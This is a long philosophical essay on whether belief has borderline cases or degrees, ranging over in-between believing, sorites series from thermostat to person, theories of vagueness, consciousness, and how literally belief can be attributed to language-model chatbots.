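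Rowbottom accepts that a single credence can't describe someone like Geraldine, but he thinks that several can. He proposes that being in between believing and not believing is having a credence that is highly sensitive to context. Often this isn't irrational, because the person has different information in mind on each occasion. If nothing but her mood has changed, her credence has still shifted, though irrationally.

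Schwitzgebel replies that this doesn't tell us what Juliet believes while she is mowing the lawn and not thinking about race. We don't normally lose our beliefs when we think about something else. But Rowbottom could describe her by the whole pattern of her credences in different contexts, which is much like describing her by her dispositions.

Schwitzgebel's better reply is that Juliet can be in both conditions at once, for example when she agrees with the conclusion of a black student's essay on racial equality while undervaluing the essay. A defender of credences might say that she is confident of the general claim but, incoherently, has too little confidence in this student. That may be true, but we would still have to decide whether someone with this mixture believes the general claim.

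Forgetting is even harder to describe as a change in credence. A man who can't recall Konstantin's surname may feel certain of it as soon as he sees it in an old address book. Before that, he couldn't think of the surname, so he wasn't giving it a credence of 0.5.

Rowbottom treats forgetting separately. He suggests that the memory might survive in full but become inaccessible at one moment, and that the belief would disappear then. This is hard to accept because many cues can prompt a memory, such as a photograph or the first letter of a name, and they are unlikely all to stop working at once. Rowbottom also points out that even the young Schwitzgebel couldn't have produced the name when blind drunk, so the example seems to imply that every belief is in-between. But drunkenness looks like an excusing condition, which would answer this objection.

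### Delusions

People with the Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. They seem to mean it, yet some never report their spouse missing to the police and calmly go on sharing a bed with the supposed impostor. In 2008, the philosopher Andy Egan proposed that explaining delusions requires states between belief and imagination. On this view, the attitude of someone who shares a bed with a supposed impostor affects their thought and behavior partly as a belief would and partly as an imagining would.

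Tumulty (2011), in *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs*, thinks we needn't look for an attitude other than belief to explain delusions. If you fail to carry the tune of "Tea for Two", you needn't be singing some other song. Similarly, we can say that a woman with the delusion that her husband is an impostor doesn't quite believe it, without naming another attitude that she has instead. Tumulty adds that the woman's odd behaviour also casts doubt on whether "my husband has been replaced" is exactly what she has in mind.

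An extra category between belief and imagination could have sharp boundaries, in which case it would be false that the woman believes her husband is an impostor. If Tumulty is right, it may be indeterminate whether she believes this.

### Archer's defence of a sharp line

Archer (2018) argues in *Why 'believes' is not a vague predicate* that there is no such thing as half-believing. Her central case is a person like Juliet, who sincerely claims one thing but in many ways behaves as if she believed the opposite. Archer thinks that this person believes exactly what she says and also has an implicit attitude that conflicts with it. We can then explain Juliet's arguments by her belief, and her surprise at the clever comment by her implicit attitude, without supposing that she half-believes anything.

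This works only if we can separate beliefs from implicit attitudes. One suggestion is that beliefs respond to evidence and implicit attitudes don't. Schwitzgebel doubts that the division is so sharp. When he starts parking somewhere new, his habits may adjust at once, without further thought. Conversely, many liberals would be slow to change their judgements about race and intelligence if the evidence began to count against them.

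*A Patchier Picture Still* discusses the philosopher Neil Levy's view that beliefs and implicit attitudes differ in how widely they respond to what a person learns. In one experiment he cites, people's implicit attitudes toward fictional characters changed to match what they were told about the characters, but didn't change again when people learned that the information was false. Levy allows that there may be no exact point at which an attitude becomes too unresponsive to be a belief. In that case, Juliet's implicit attitude could be a borderline belief, and dividing her state into a belief and an implicit attitude wouldn't have removed the vagueness.

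Archer also has an argument that doesn't depend on any particular case. She says that a belief helps to explain a person's behaviour but is also what the person takes to be true, and that this shows in how we deliberate about what to believe and how we find out what we already believe. We can apply this to Juliet. When someone asks whether she believes the races are equal, she thinks about the evidence, finds it convincing and says yes, without reviewing her conduct in class. If the evidence were weaker, she could suspend judgement, but she couldn't half-believe that the races are equal.

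Schwitzgebel can reply that this settles what Juliet *judges*, but that judging is an event and may not produce the lasting condition of belief. In his own case, he sincerely says that family matters more than work, but he leaves for work early, comes home late and is more elated by his own prestige than by his son's successes at school. When his wife asks whether he really believes it, he thinks the best answer is "kind of". Archer could answer that Schwitzgebel is admitting to weak commitment, not to a partial belief.

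Which of them is right about Juliet depends partly on what we use the word "belief" for. Schwitzgebel argues on openly pragmatic grounds that sincere judgement isn't enough for belief, because if it were, people would find it too easy to think themselves free of racism. Someone with other purposes might reasonably use the word differently. Forgetting is therefore better evidence of vagueness. A man trying to remember a surname has no evidence to weigh, and he will give different answers on different days about whether he knows it.

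### Borderline cases without degrees

Moon gives three arguments that belief does not come in degrees, including one from language and one from intuition. We can have much or little confidence, hope, fear or doubt that something is so, but "I have much belief that she is the one" makes no sense. Moon concedes that this linguistic argument won't persuade everyone, since some philosophers think it is fine to say that John believes something more than Jane does. The argument from intuition compares believing to seeing. You can see a panda more or less clearly, but you can't more or less see it, and Moon thinks believing is similar.

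His third argument concerns what it takes for any property to come in degrees. Mass does, because weighing 5 grams and weighing 25 grams are both ways of having mass, and one is more mass than the other. A credence of 0.1 isn't a way of believing, so the full range of credences can't be degrees of believing. If we count only credences above some threshold, belief is like being a millionaire. Someone with $1,000,010 has more money than someone with $1,000,005 but isn't more of a millionaire, and someone with a higher credence above the threshold likewise doesn't believe to a greater degree.

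Moon's argument considers only confidence, but it also seems to work for Schwitzgebel's profiles. Matching a small part of a profile isn't a way of believing, and two people who both match well enough may be equally believers even if one of them matches better.

However, Moon holds that being tall, like being a millionaire, does not come in degrees, although height does. "Tall" is also a standard example of a vague word, with plenty of borderline cases. So even if all of Moon's arguments succeed, they don't show that belief has no borderline cases, and he and Schwitzgebel could both be right.

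### Keefe's vague beliefs

If believing something is being confident enough in it, putting the threshold at 0.75 instead of 0.749 seems arbitrary. Some philosophers avoid this by identifying belief with complete certainty. Keefe (2026) objects in *Belief, Certainty and Vagueness* that we would then believe almost nothing. She is a little less sure that Bern is in Switzerland than that London is in England, but she believes both.

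Roger Clarke's version of the certainty view allows us more beliefs. Clarke says that in a relaxed setting we ignore far-fetched possibilities, such as a conspiracy to mislead us about Bern, and so we are certain for the time being. Keefe replies that there is no clear line between the possibilities someone is ignoring and those they have implicitly in mind. The certainty view was supposed to be precise, but the lack of a clear line makes it vague again.

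She recommends accepting that belief has a vague boundary, and she thinks the vagueness has more than one dimension. Just as whether grains of sand form a heap depends on their arrangement as well as their number, whether someone believes something may depend on more than their confidence. She mentions Schwitzgebel's example of a forgotten surname as a case that falling confidence may not capture.

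The drawback is that we can't always combine our beliefs. Suppose an author is 99% sure of each of 300 independent claims in her book. She can be about 95% sure that any five of them are all true (0.99⁵), but only about 5% sure that all 300 are (0.99³⁰⁰). Keefe concludes that the author can rationally believe each claim and also believe that the book contains a mistake. This means giving up the principle that it is always rational to believe what follows from our beliefs taken together.

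Keefe (2026), in *Vague beliefs and reasoning*, argues that vague beliefs are pervasive and that recognising them helps to explain how we ought to reason. In a vague belief, it is unclear whether the person's state is a belief at all, though its content could be precise, like the spelling of a surname. Keefe distinguishes these from beliefs with vague contents. For example, Ana may definitely believe that her flatmate is tall, even though "tall" is vague.

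### Borderline believers

Juliet is a borderline believer of one proposition, but she clearly believes thousands of others. A borderline case of being a believer *at all* would be something for which there is nothing it clearly believes, but at least one thing it doesn't clearly fail to believe. Frogs, infants and simple machines are possible examples.

If "believes" never has borderline cases, as Archer holds, then there are no borderline believers, since a believer is just something that believes at least one thing. But her argument from deliberation and introspection is about creatures that can ask themselves what is true and what they believe, so it is hard to see how it could apply to a frog.

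The human cases remove that obstacle, but they don't show that borderline believers exist. Someone can half know one poem and know fifty others perfectly. Without the fifty, it would be unclear whether this person knew any poem. We may not be able to take away Juliet's clear beliefs in the same way, because beliefs depend on one another more than poems do. Ana goes to the fridge because she believes there is milk in it, wants milk and knows where the fridge is. Schwitzgebel says that the profiles would have little purpose if in-between cases were the norm, because a profile is useful only if people who match part of it usually match the rest. Someone with a threshold view could conclude that a creature with only fragments of profiles has no beliefs, not even borderline ones.

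Juliet is also a poor model for a simple machine, because she has many dispositions that fit the belief in equality and many that fit its opposite. When the blanket control registers cold, it has one disposition from the profile, to turn on the heat, and almost none of the others, and its dispositions don't conflict. Schwitzgebel designed his account for human beings, and it gives a central role to conscious experiences such as feeling surprised, so a machine with no experiences would lack a whole category of dispositions.

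Forgetting and learning are closer to the machine's case, because the person lacks some of the relevant dispositions but has none that conflict with the belief. The closest case may be an infant acquiring its first beliefs. A newborn presumably has none, and a three-year-old has thousands. Unless the child's first belief acquired enough of its profile all at once, there was a time when the child had only partial beliefs. A threshold theorist can say that the earlier states were perceptions or mere reactions, not partial beliefs, but would still have to explain how the first belief developed from them.

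## The sorites argument from thermostat to person

Nobody can name the day on which a child forms its first belief. It is just as hard to pick out the first believer in a series of devices that runs from a plain thermostat (device 1) to a copy of Ana (device 1,000). Each device has slightly more of whatever distinguishes Ana from a thermostat than the one before it, starting with the senses, facts and tasks that Dennett added to his thermostat. The later steps replace electronics with living cells, to accommodate the view that only living things have beliefs. Unlike Swampman, every device has a history of years of training and use.

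A thousand steps is probably too few. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so if the steps were equal, each would add about 86 million. Anyone who thinks that adding that many could turn a non-believer into a believer can imagine a longer row with smaller steps, and the argument works the same way.

A row like this is a sorites series, a chain of cases, each barely different from the next, that runs from one where a word clearly applies to one where it clearly doesn't. "Sorites" comes from the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces the original puzzle to the fourth century BC. In that puzzle, one grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding one more never seems to turn what isn't a heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap either.

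### The argument in both directions

Let B(n) mean "device n believes something". We can start from Ana's copy and work down:

1. B(1,000).
2. For every n above 1, if B(n), then B(n − 1).
3. So B(1).

Or we can start from the thermostat and work up:

1. Not B(1).
2. For every n below 1,000, if not B(n), then not B(n + 1).
3. So not B(1,000).

McCarthy would accept that the thermostat believes something. But we could extend the row downward by removing parts from the thermostat until only a lump of metal is left, and by the same reasoning the lump would have beliefs too. If we instead assumed that the lump has no beliefs and worked up from there, we would conclude that people have never had any either.

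Both arguments make the same general claim about neighbours, that a device without beliefs never comes just before a device with them. This claim is false if Ana's copy has beliefs and the lump of metal has none. The logician George Boolos pointed out that such claims have absurd consequences even without the small steps. This one directly implies that if Ana's copy believes something, so does the lump of metal. We tend to miss this because we think only about neighbours.

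Someone with a graded view can reject the claim because small differences add up. If each device is slightly less of a believer than the one before it, a long enough row can end with something that isn't a believer at all. Someone with a threshold view can also reject the claim. Suppose a believer must be able to use its states in inference. Devices at one end of the row may clearly meet this condition, those at the other end may clearly fail it, and those in the middle, where the claim about neighbours fails, may partly meet it.

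The same puzzle arises for words that nobody wants to give up, such as "child". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a day-old baby, who is clearly a child. One more day never seems to stop anyone being a child, so the argument concludes that a person 36,500 days old is a child too. In 1979, the philosopher Peter Unger accepted that words like "child" apply to nothing. Even if he was right, the argument would give us no more reason to doubt that people have beliefs than to doubt that there are children.

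However, if the claim about neighbours is false, classical logic implies that somewhere in the row a device that believes nothing is followed by one that believes something. This result is awkward, and theories of vagueness disagree about how to understand it.

### A hidden line or no particular line

Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that we can't discover. On this view, some device in the series, say number 413, is the first believer.

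Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of epistemicism, explains why we could never find out where the boundary is. Suppose someone looks at device 413 and says, correctly, that it has beliefs. Device 412 is almost identical, so they would have said the same about it and been wrong. They were right about device 413 only by luck, so they didn't know that it had beliefs. We can know that a device has beliefs only if its neighbours have them too, and at the boundary one neighbour doesn't.

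Epistemicism lets us keep ordinary logic, but it is hard to see what could put the boundary at 413. Williamson answers that the boundary depends on how speakers use the word "believes", in a way too complicated for anyone to work out. Many philosophers find this incredible. Hartry Field denies that a rational man could even fear that he has just crossed the threshold of old age. An epistemicist can reply by asking the man to bet. If he bets against each possible threshold and becomes old, he must lose one of the bets.

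Even if epistemicism is true, it gives little support to threshold views of belief. The line at 413 would exist because of how we use a word, and the difference between devices 412 and 413 might be a single trivial component. Epistemicists also think an exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, but a difference of one hair is still unimportant.

*Supervaluationists* think that our use of "believes" does not settle where the boundary lies. Suppose we could make the word precise by drawing a line anywhere between devices 300 and 700 without misusing it. Supervaluationists count a sentence as true if it is true wherever we draw the line in that range, and false if it is false wherever we draw it. On this view, it is true that device 900 has beliefs, false that device 100 has them, and neither true nor false that device 500 does.

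It is also true that some device is the first believer, because every acceptable line makes one of them first. But it is not true of any particular device that it is the first, because a different acceptable line would make a different device first. Similarly, if a committee has shortlisted three Welsh towns for its next meeting, we know that the meeting will be in Wales, but we cannot say which town it will be in.

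Critics complain that "some device is the first believer" sounds exactly like the claim that there is a sharp boundary, so supervaluationists have to add that they don't mean it that way. They also need to explain why borderline cases puzzle us. As MacFarlane reports, Stephen Schiffer objects that if it were neither true nor false that a man is bald, we ought to recognise this and not be tempted to give either answer. Yet people are tempted by both answers about baldness, as they are about whether a frog has beliefs. A supervaluationist could reply that we often can't tell whether a case is borderline, so we can't be sure that neither answer is right.

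### Degrees of truth

Another approach gives every sentence a degree of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose that the truth of "device n believes something" falls evenly from 1 for Ana's copy to 0 for the thermostat, so that its value is (n − 1)/999. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz proposed a rule for calculating the value of a conditional sentence:

v(if P, then Q) = min(1, 1 − v(P) + v(Q))

A conditional is completely true unless its second part is less true than its first, in which case its value is 1 minus the difference. The difference between neighbours in the row is always 1/999, so every sentence of the form "if device n believes something, then so does device n − 1" has a value of about 0.999.

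| Steps down from Ana's copy | Device | Truth of "it believes something" | Truth of the conditional for the next step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.999 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.999 |
| 900 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.999 |
| 999 | 1 | 0.00 | – |

This explains well why the argument is tempting. We accept each step because it is almost perfectly true, but each one lowers the conclusion's degree of truth by about 0.001, and after 999 steps it reaches zero.

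Degree theorists disagree about how to classify the mistake. If an argument is valid when completely true premises guarantee a completely true conclusion, this one is valid, but some of its premises are slightly less than completely true. The philosopher Kenton Machina proposed that the conclusion of a valid argument must be at least as true as its least true premise. By that standard the argument is invalid, because its premises are all at least 0.999 true and its conclusion has a value of 0.

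The usual rules for "and" and "not" cause more trouble. A sentence joined by "and" is as true as its less true half, and the value of "not P" is 1 minus the value of P. "Device 500 believes something and device 500 doesn't believe anything" is therefore about half true, though it is a contradiction. One might defend this result by pointing to how people talk. Experiments suggest that people are about as ready to say that a borderline case both fits and doesn't fit a description as to say that it does neither, which is consistent with the "yes and no" answers that Stich got about the Hindenburg.

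This defence is less convincing for pairs of devices. "Device 500 believes something but device 501 doesn't" is also about half true on these rules. Yet device 501 has everything device 500 has and slightly more, so nobody who understood the row would be tempted to say this. A supervaluationist can call the sentence simply false, because no acceptable line would count device 500 as a believer but not device 501.

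The numbers also need a justification, since nothing about the devices makes 0.90 a better value for number 900 than 0.93. The even fall was only an assumption, and someone with a threshold view could choose a different curve. Suppose a believer must be able to draw inferences, and the devices acquire this ability between numbers 600 and 650. The truth of "it believes something" could then stay at 0 up to device 600, rise evenly to 1 by device 650 and stay there. Between those two devices each conditional would be 0.98 true, and every other conditional would be completely true. So we can accept degrees of truth without accepting that everything from a thermostat to a person believes to some degree.

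### Moving the line as we go

Contextualists think that the boundary of a vague word shifts during a conversation. Suppose a judge starts at the thermostat and has to say of each device whether it believes anything. She says "no" until, say, device 600, where she switches to "yes". According to Diana Raffman, the switch also changes what she would say about the devices she has just passed. If she turned back, she would keep saying "yes" for a while, perhaps down to device 450. Raffman and two psychologists found this pattern when they tested people on a sorites series.

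If this is right, the judge never draws the line between two neighbouring devices, such as 599 and 600, while she is comparing them. We find the claim about neighbours convincing because it is true of whichever pair we are considering. It doesn't follow that it is true of all the pairs at once when the boundary is fixed.

Jason Stanley objects that we can phrase the argument so that the boundary can't move: "If device 1,000 believes something then device 999 does too, and if device 999 does then device 998 does too…" The word "believes" appears only once, so its meaning seems unable to change along the way. Raffman answers that we can say "That elephant is big, and so is that flea", where the standard for being big clearly changes.

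A more serious difficulty is that Raffman's theory describes how people classify things. It may explain why we find the sorites argument convincing, but we also want to know which devices have beliefs, and that shouldn't depend on whether a judge starts from the thermostat or from the person.

### The first mammal

The ancestors of any living animal form a real series of this kind. Dennett uses them in an argument that he adapted from the philosopher David Sanford. Gustafsson (2023), in *Dennett's prime-mammal objection to the consequence argument*, sets it out roughly as follows:

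1. Every mammal's mother is a mammal.
2. The number of mammals that have ever lived is finite.
3. If there has ever been a mammal, then its mother, its grandmother and all its earlier ancestors in that line were mammals, so there have been infinitely many.
4. So there have never been any mammals.

Mammals plainly exist, so something is wrong with the argument. A mouse's distant ancestors were reptile-like animals that weren't mammals, and many of the animals in between are unclear cases. Sanford (1975) concluded in *Infinity and vagueness* that a finite series need not have a definite first member if the word that picks out its members is vague. A general claim such as "every mammal's mother is a mammal" can fail to be true even though nobody can produce a clear counterexample.

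Dennett was targeting arguments against free will on which none of our choices can be up to us because their causes stretch back to events that weren't. Gustafsson replies that at least one of these arguments doesn't work by small steps, so the comparison with mammals doesn't apply to it. The comparison fits belief better, because replacing "mammal" with "believer" gives an argument that has the same form and fails for the same reason. Pollack (2006) draws this parallel in *Rings and Bridges* and concludes that it is a mistake to insist on a boundary in the history of intentionality.

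That is right if "boundary" means a sharp one. But it doesn't follow that having beliefs is a matter of degree. Being a mammal, like being tall on Moon's account, has borderline cases but no degrees. A whale isn't less of a mammal than a mouse. Feeding young on milk is a good condition for being a mammal, even though milk glands evolved gradually and some extinct animals must have been borderline cases. Schwitzgebel points out that cars, lorries and bicycles all seem equally clear cases of vehicles, though a motor home with its wheels off is a borderline case.

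A condition for belief could have no sharp boundary and still be met equally by everything well past it. Suppose a believer must be able to draw inferences. There may be no first device in the row that can, yet all the devices from 700 upward might be believers to exactly the same extent. Dennett advises us to "quell our desire to draw lines", in a passage from his book *Intuition Pumps* quoted in Psybertron's *Hold Your Definition*. This is good advice for anyone looking for the first believer, but it gives us no reason to stop looking for the condition that believers meet.

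The sorites argument also cannot settle the dispute between graded and threshold views, because that dispute is about devices far from any borderline. Suppose device 200 has several more senses than device 100, but neither can infer anything. Both sides can agree that the row contains no sharp line and still disagree about whether device 200 is more of a believer than device 100.

### Several dimensions and a blurred borderline region

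There are many ways to get from a thermostat to Ana, not just the one row we have been assuming, since we could add senses, memory, inference or language in any order. *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith 2025) discusses a scheme of Dennett's that puts minds in a single order. Creatures that learn by trial and error rank above those that can't, those that try out options internally rank higher still, and those that use language and other social tools to benefit from one another's discoveries are at the top. In 2015 the psychologists Russell Gray and Alex Taylor discussed a version with more levels, but they had doubts about picturing minds as a tower.

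Suppose we build two rows of devices, each running from thermostat to person. In the first, we add all the senses and perceptual constancies before any inference. In the second, we add inference and language first. Halfway up the first row is a device that perceives its surroundings about as well as a bee does but draws no conclusions. Halfway up the second is something like the sensorless program that reasons about Ana's flat. Burge would say that the bee-like device represents the world, while Brandom would consider the reasoner a better candidate for a believer. They disagree about which capacities a believer needs, rather than how much of a given capacity it needs.

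Schwitzgebel distinguishes two ways a word can be unclear. It may be unclear where on a scale the word starts to apply, or which kind of thing it refers to. Papineau emphasises the second in the case of consciousness. His example is a people with a word for whale oil who begin to use a petroleum product that looks and works just like it. If nothing in their earlier use settled whether the word meant a substance or anything with that appearance and use, there may be no answer to whether it applies to the new product. "Belief" could be unclear in the same way, because perception, inference, language and action nearly always come together in adult humans, and we never had to decide which of them mattered.

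Degree theory deals badly with this kind of unclarity. If the two halfway devices are both believers to degree 0.5, then adding one more sense to the bee-like device should make it more of a believer than the reasoner. But most of us wouldn't draw that conclusion, because we weren't confident that the two were exactly equal. A supervaluationist can handle the case more easily, by saying that some acceptable ways of making "believes" precise give more weight to perception and others to inference. It is then neither true nor false that either device is more of a believer than the other.

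The borderline region has unclear edges too. Dusk lies between day and night, for example, but we can't say exactly when it begins. It was therefore artificial to suppose that the borderline devices run from 300 to 700. If device 299 definitely has no beliefs and device 300 is borderline, we have only moved the sharp line, and adding a category of borderline borderline cases would move it again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some philosophers, including Crispin Wright, deny that borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, and that Raffman finds it telling that nobody talks about borderline borderline cases. But a threshold theorist can accept blurred edges, because we can say that a thermostat definitely has no beliefs without knowing which device is the last that definitely has none.

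### Whether consciousness could supply a sharp line

Many philosophers think that consciousness, unlike baldness, can't have borderline cases. There is either something it is like to be a snail, or there isn't. If intentionality depends on consciousness, perhaps it has a sharp line after all:

1. Nothing has intentionality unless it is conscious.
2. It is never borderline whether something is conscious.
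3. So there is a sharp line between things that have intentionality and things that don't. The same goes for belief, which is a kind of intentional state.

Searle seems to have accepted both premises. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he argued that a state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could be conscious, and Schwitzgebel lists him among those who reject borderline consciousness.

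The conclusion doesn't follow, though. Suppose that device 401 is the first conscious device. Then devices 1 to 400 definitely believe nothing, but it could still be unclear which of the conscious devices have beliefs. Similarly, a person must have a licence to be an experienced licensed driver, and gets it on a particular day, but becomes experienced gradually. A sharp line for intentionality would also require that being conscious is enough for having it, perhaps because every experience is about something. A sharp line for belief would require more, since an experience of cold isn't yet a belief that it is cold.

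The claim that intentionality requires consciousness must also account for beliefs that aren't currently conscious. Ana still believes that there is milk in the fridge when she is asleep or thinking about something else. Searle's version allows for this by requiring only that a state *could* become conscious. But that condition has borderline cases. A half-forgotten surname might come to mind easily, or only with a lot of help, or never. So the condition could be vague even if consciousness itself has a sharp boundary.

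People who think consciousness has a sharp boundary usually think so because they can't imagine anything in between. When we try to picture a snail that is only borderline conscious, we picture either a dim experience, which is still an experience, or nothing at all. Michael Antony turns this into an argument about concepts. To understand a vague word such as "bald", we have to be able to imagine a series of heads with less and less hair. For consciousness, there seems to be nothing we can vary in this way. If we vary the experiences, every member of the series is already conscious, and if we vary the brain, we rely on a theory of how brains produce consciousness, and that theory isn't part of the concept of consciousness.

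Schwitzgebel thinks this asks too much. We want to know what it would be like to be borderline conscious, but there is nothing it is determinately like. This is like looking at a crowd through a filter that hides everyone who isn't definitely bald and concluding that nobody is borderline bald. He argues that Antony has shown, at most, that our concept of consciousness is incomplete. In 1500, people may have thought that there were borderline cases between lead and gold, and that everything was either alive or not. They were wrong on both points, but they could still talk about gold and living things.

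For his positive case, he sets aside the views that nothing is conscious and that everything is, and argues that a sharp line fits poorly with what we know about brains. According to most scientific theories, consciousness depends on something that comes in degrees, such as how widely information is available across the brain. He considers two ways to defend a sharp line anyway and rejects both.

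The line might be like the freezing point of water, where a small change in temperature greatly changes many properties together. But we don't find such a change every time someone falls asleep or goes under anaesthetic, or at any point in a child's development or across the animal kingdom. If consciousness appears suddenly while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, it seems to make almost no difference to anything.

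Alternatively, consciousness might begin with the smallest possible amount, as having money begins with a single penny. We wouldn't expect so little consciousness to have noticeable effects. But it is hard to say which animal has only that much. A lizard has complicated vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably sees more than a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. To find something simple enough, we have to consider simpler and simpler systems, and David Chalmers followed this line of thought all the way to the thermostat.

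Devices make a sharp line even harder to believe in, because engineers can choose how a device's processes share information. Schwitzgebel points out in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that a designer can make information available to some of a system's processes but not others. In the series from thermostat to person, we could add connections between processes one at a time.

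This is a strong case for anyone who thinks that consciousness depends on the physical organisation of a brain or machine. Schwitzgebel admits that someone who is sure that consciousness is sharp could reject that assumption instead. Michael Tye tries to keep both the sharpness and the dependence on physical organisation. He argues that consciousness has a sharp ingredient, consciousness*, which all matter has. Whether an animal is conscious also depends on how its matter is arranged, and this can be borderline. But if Tye is right, the plain thermostat has consciousness* just as definitely as Ana does, so consciousness* can't mark where belief begins.

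## Literal, approximate and figurative belief attributions

Device 500 in the row from thermostat to person may be a borderline believer. Suppose someone says that it believes the room is cold. We might be tempted to call this statement half literal and half metaphorical, for the following reason:

1. Device 500 partly meets the conditions for believing that the room is cold.
2. So "Device 500 believes that the room is cold" is partly true.
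3. So the sentence is partly literal.

The step from 1 to 2 works for some conditions and not others. Suppose a driver needs to pass a theory test and a road test to get a licence. If Ana has passed only the theory test, she has met half the conditions, but "Ana has a licence" is false. Belief may be similar. If a believer must both perceive and infer, a program that can only infer believes nothing. The step is more reasonable on Schwitzgebel's account, where believing something means matching enough of a profile.

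The step from 2 to 3 confuses the sense of a word with the truth of a sentence. When we call a man with thinning hair bald, we use "bald" in its ordinary sense, not metaphorically, even though he is a borderline case. And if Ana says there is milk in the fridge when there is none, her sentence is false but still literal.

A use of a word can also be partly literal because the word's meaning is changing. People presumably first called a computer's pointing device a "mouse" because it looked like one, and now this is a standard sense of the word. In between, it may have been unclear whether the word was still a metaphor. "Believes" may be changing in the same way. How far it has changed depends on how people use the word, not on how closely any device resembles a person.

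### Six readings of one sentence

Ana asks a chatbot whether she can freeze milk, and it outputs "Yes, but leave room for it to expand." She tells her flatmate, "The model believes that you can freeze milk." We could understand her in at least six ways:

| Reading | A similar everyday sentence |
|---|---|
| Literal and true | "My flatmate believes that you can freeze milk" |
| Literal and borderline | "He is bald", about a man with thinning hair |
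| Literal and false, but close enough | "It's three o'clock", at 2:58 |
| True in a revised sense | "This computer has a mouse" |
| True within a fiction | "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street" |
| Figurative | "My lawn is thirsty" |

Ana could also be plainly wrong, so that her sentence is literal and not even close to true.

How to read a belief attribution depends partly on the speaker. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls an attribution "unironic" if the speaker would sincerely stand by it on reflection, and "ironic" if it is like a reader's remarks about a character in a novel. Some users of companion chatbots may not know which kind they are making.

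### Literal and true

Biologists write that neurons prefer, fruit flies decide and bacteria communicate linguistically. In *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor (2014) argues that we should take these reports literally by default. Her view, which she calls Literalism, doesn't imply that the reports are true. As a review of her book *Pieces of Mind* explains, it may turn out that neurons don't predict anything, but scientists who say they do are using "predict" in the same sense as when we say that a child predicts something.

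Figdor argues in *Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that we may learn about minds from the human case without making humans the standard for having one. This is her reply to the many readers who will feel that psychological words properly belong to people. She points out that we already accept this for perception. Dogs' noses are very unlike ours, but nobody thinks that dogs smell things only figuratively. Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a literalist*, objects that Figdor relies on controversial interpretations of scientific models, and that even if these interpretations were correct, they wouldn't show that psychological words are undergoing a radical change.

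*On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024) argues that statements about how confident a model is should be read literally. Scientists support these statements with measurements, which suggests that they think there is a fact to measure. This is good evidence that they mean the statements literally, but it doesn't show that the statements are true. Chemists also used measurements to support claims about phlogiston, which they meant literally, and phlogiston doesn't exist.

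Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that many attributions to language models are true as well as literal. Applied to Ana's chatbot, their argument is:

1. The chatbot understands Ana's questions about food and answers them.
2. If something can reliably give correct answers to many different questions about a subject, it has some knowledge of that subject.
3. Anything that knows something also believes it.
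4. So the chatbot has beliefs about food.

By similar steps, they conclude that models like ChatGPT have intentions and goals and can reason. They present the first premise as a simple observation and the later steps as reasonable inferences, not definitions. This is how they answer thought experiments like Block's lookup table, since an inference can be reasonable even if its conclusion could be false. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably conclude that he is the murderer, though he might not be.

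However, a pocket calculator also reliably produces correct answers to a variety of arithmetic questions. If this counts as answering, the second premise implies that the calculator knows arithmetic. If it doesn't count, because the calculator understands nothing, the first premise already assumes that the chatbot is different, which a sceptic will deny.

In reply to a related objection, Cappelen and Dever argue that unless we credit a model with knowledge, its correct answers look like an unexplained fluke and we have no reason to rely on it. But we rely on calculators without crediting them with knowledge, because we know why their answers are correct. So their reply depends on whether we can explain a model's answers equally well without mentioning knowledge.

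### Literal and borderline

Since Schwitzgebel's profiles include conscious experiences, he concludes in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* that something without them could be at best an in-between believer, however well it behaved. If Ana's chatbot has no experiences but does everything else a believer does, her sentence is literal and borderline.

Shevlin sets consciousness aside and suggests that language models may be "minimal cognitive agents", which have beliefs, desires and intentions but perhaps no other mental states. On this view, belief-like states vary in how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine in inference and how much feeling accompanies them, among other things. A chess computer's states are useful only for chess, whereas a language model's cover almost everything people write about. Shevlin hopes this description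 will let us attribute beliefs to models without ignoring how those beliefs differ from ours.

Beliefs vary along several dimensions, but this doesn't show that any of them are borderline. Shevlin contrasts political convictions, which people hold deeply and with strong feelings, with beliefs about where they left their glasses, which they acquire and discard easily. These are very different, but both are clearly beliefs. A model's states could likewise be unusual and still clearly be beliefs, or be so unusual that they clearly aren't. To show that the model's states are borderline, we would need to know which differences matter to the ordinary use of "believes".

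### Loose speech

Loose speech is saying something that isn't quite true but is close enough for the purpose. If Ana says "It's three o'clock" at 2:58, what she says is strictly false, but it is close enough if she has a bus to catch at half past. Two minutes might matter a great deal if she were launching a rocket.

Loose speech differs from vagueness. "Three o'clock" names an exact time, so if Ana says "It's three o'clock" at 2:58, a pedant can correct her. Nobody can correct us in this way for calling the man with thinning hair bald, because counting his hairs won't show whether he is strictly bald. A sentence can also be close to the truth without being true to a high degree. Even on a theory that allows degrees of truth, "It's three o'clock" could have a value of zero at 2:58. Loose speech can also be vague, though, since there may be no exact number of minutes at which "three o'clock"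 stops being close enough.

If Ana is speaking loosely when she says the chatbot believes that you can freeze milk, the chatbot doesn't have that belief, but it is close enough to having it for her purposes. For example, she can predict that it will suggest freezing her leftover milk before a holiday.

Cappelen and Dever argue against treating ordinary talk about models as loose speech. They observe that someone who says her fridge is angry will take it back if asked whether fridges can be angry, while someone who says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London will insist that it did. This suggests she means it literally, but their examples use words like "told", "found" and "answered" rather than "believes". If we asked Ana whether the chatbot really *believes* that you can freeze milk, she might well say only that it told her so.

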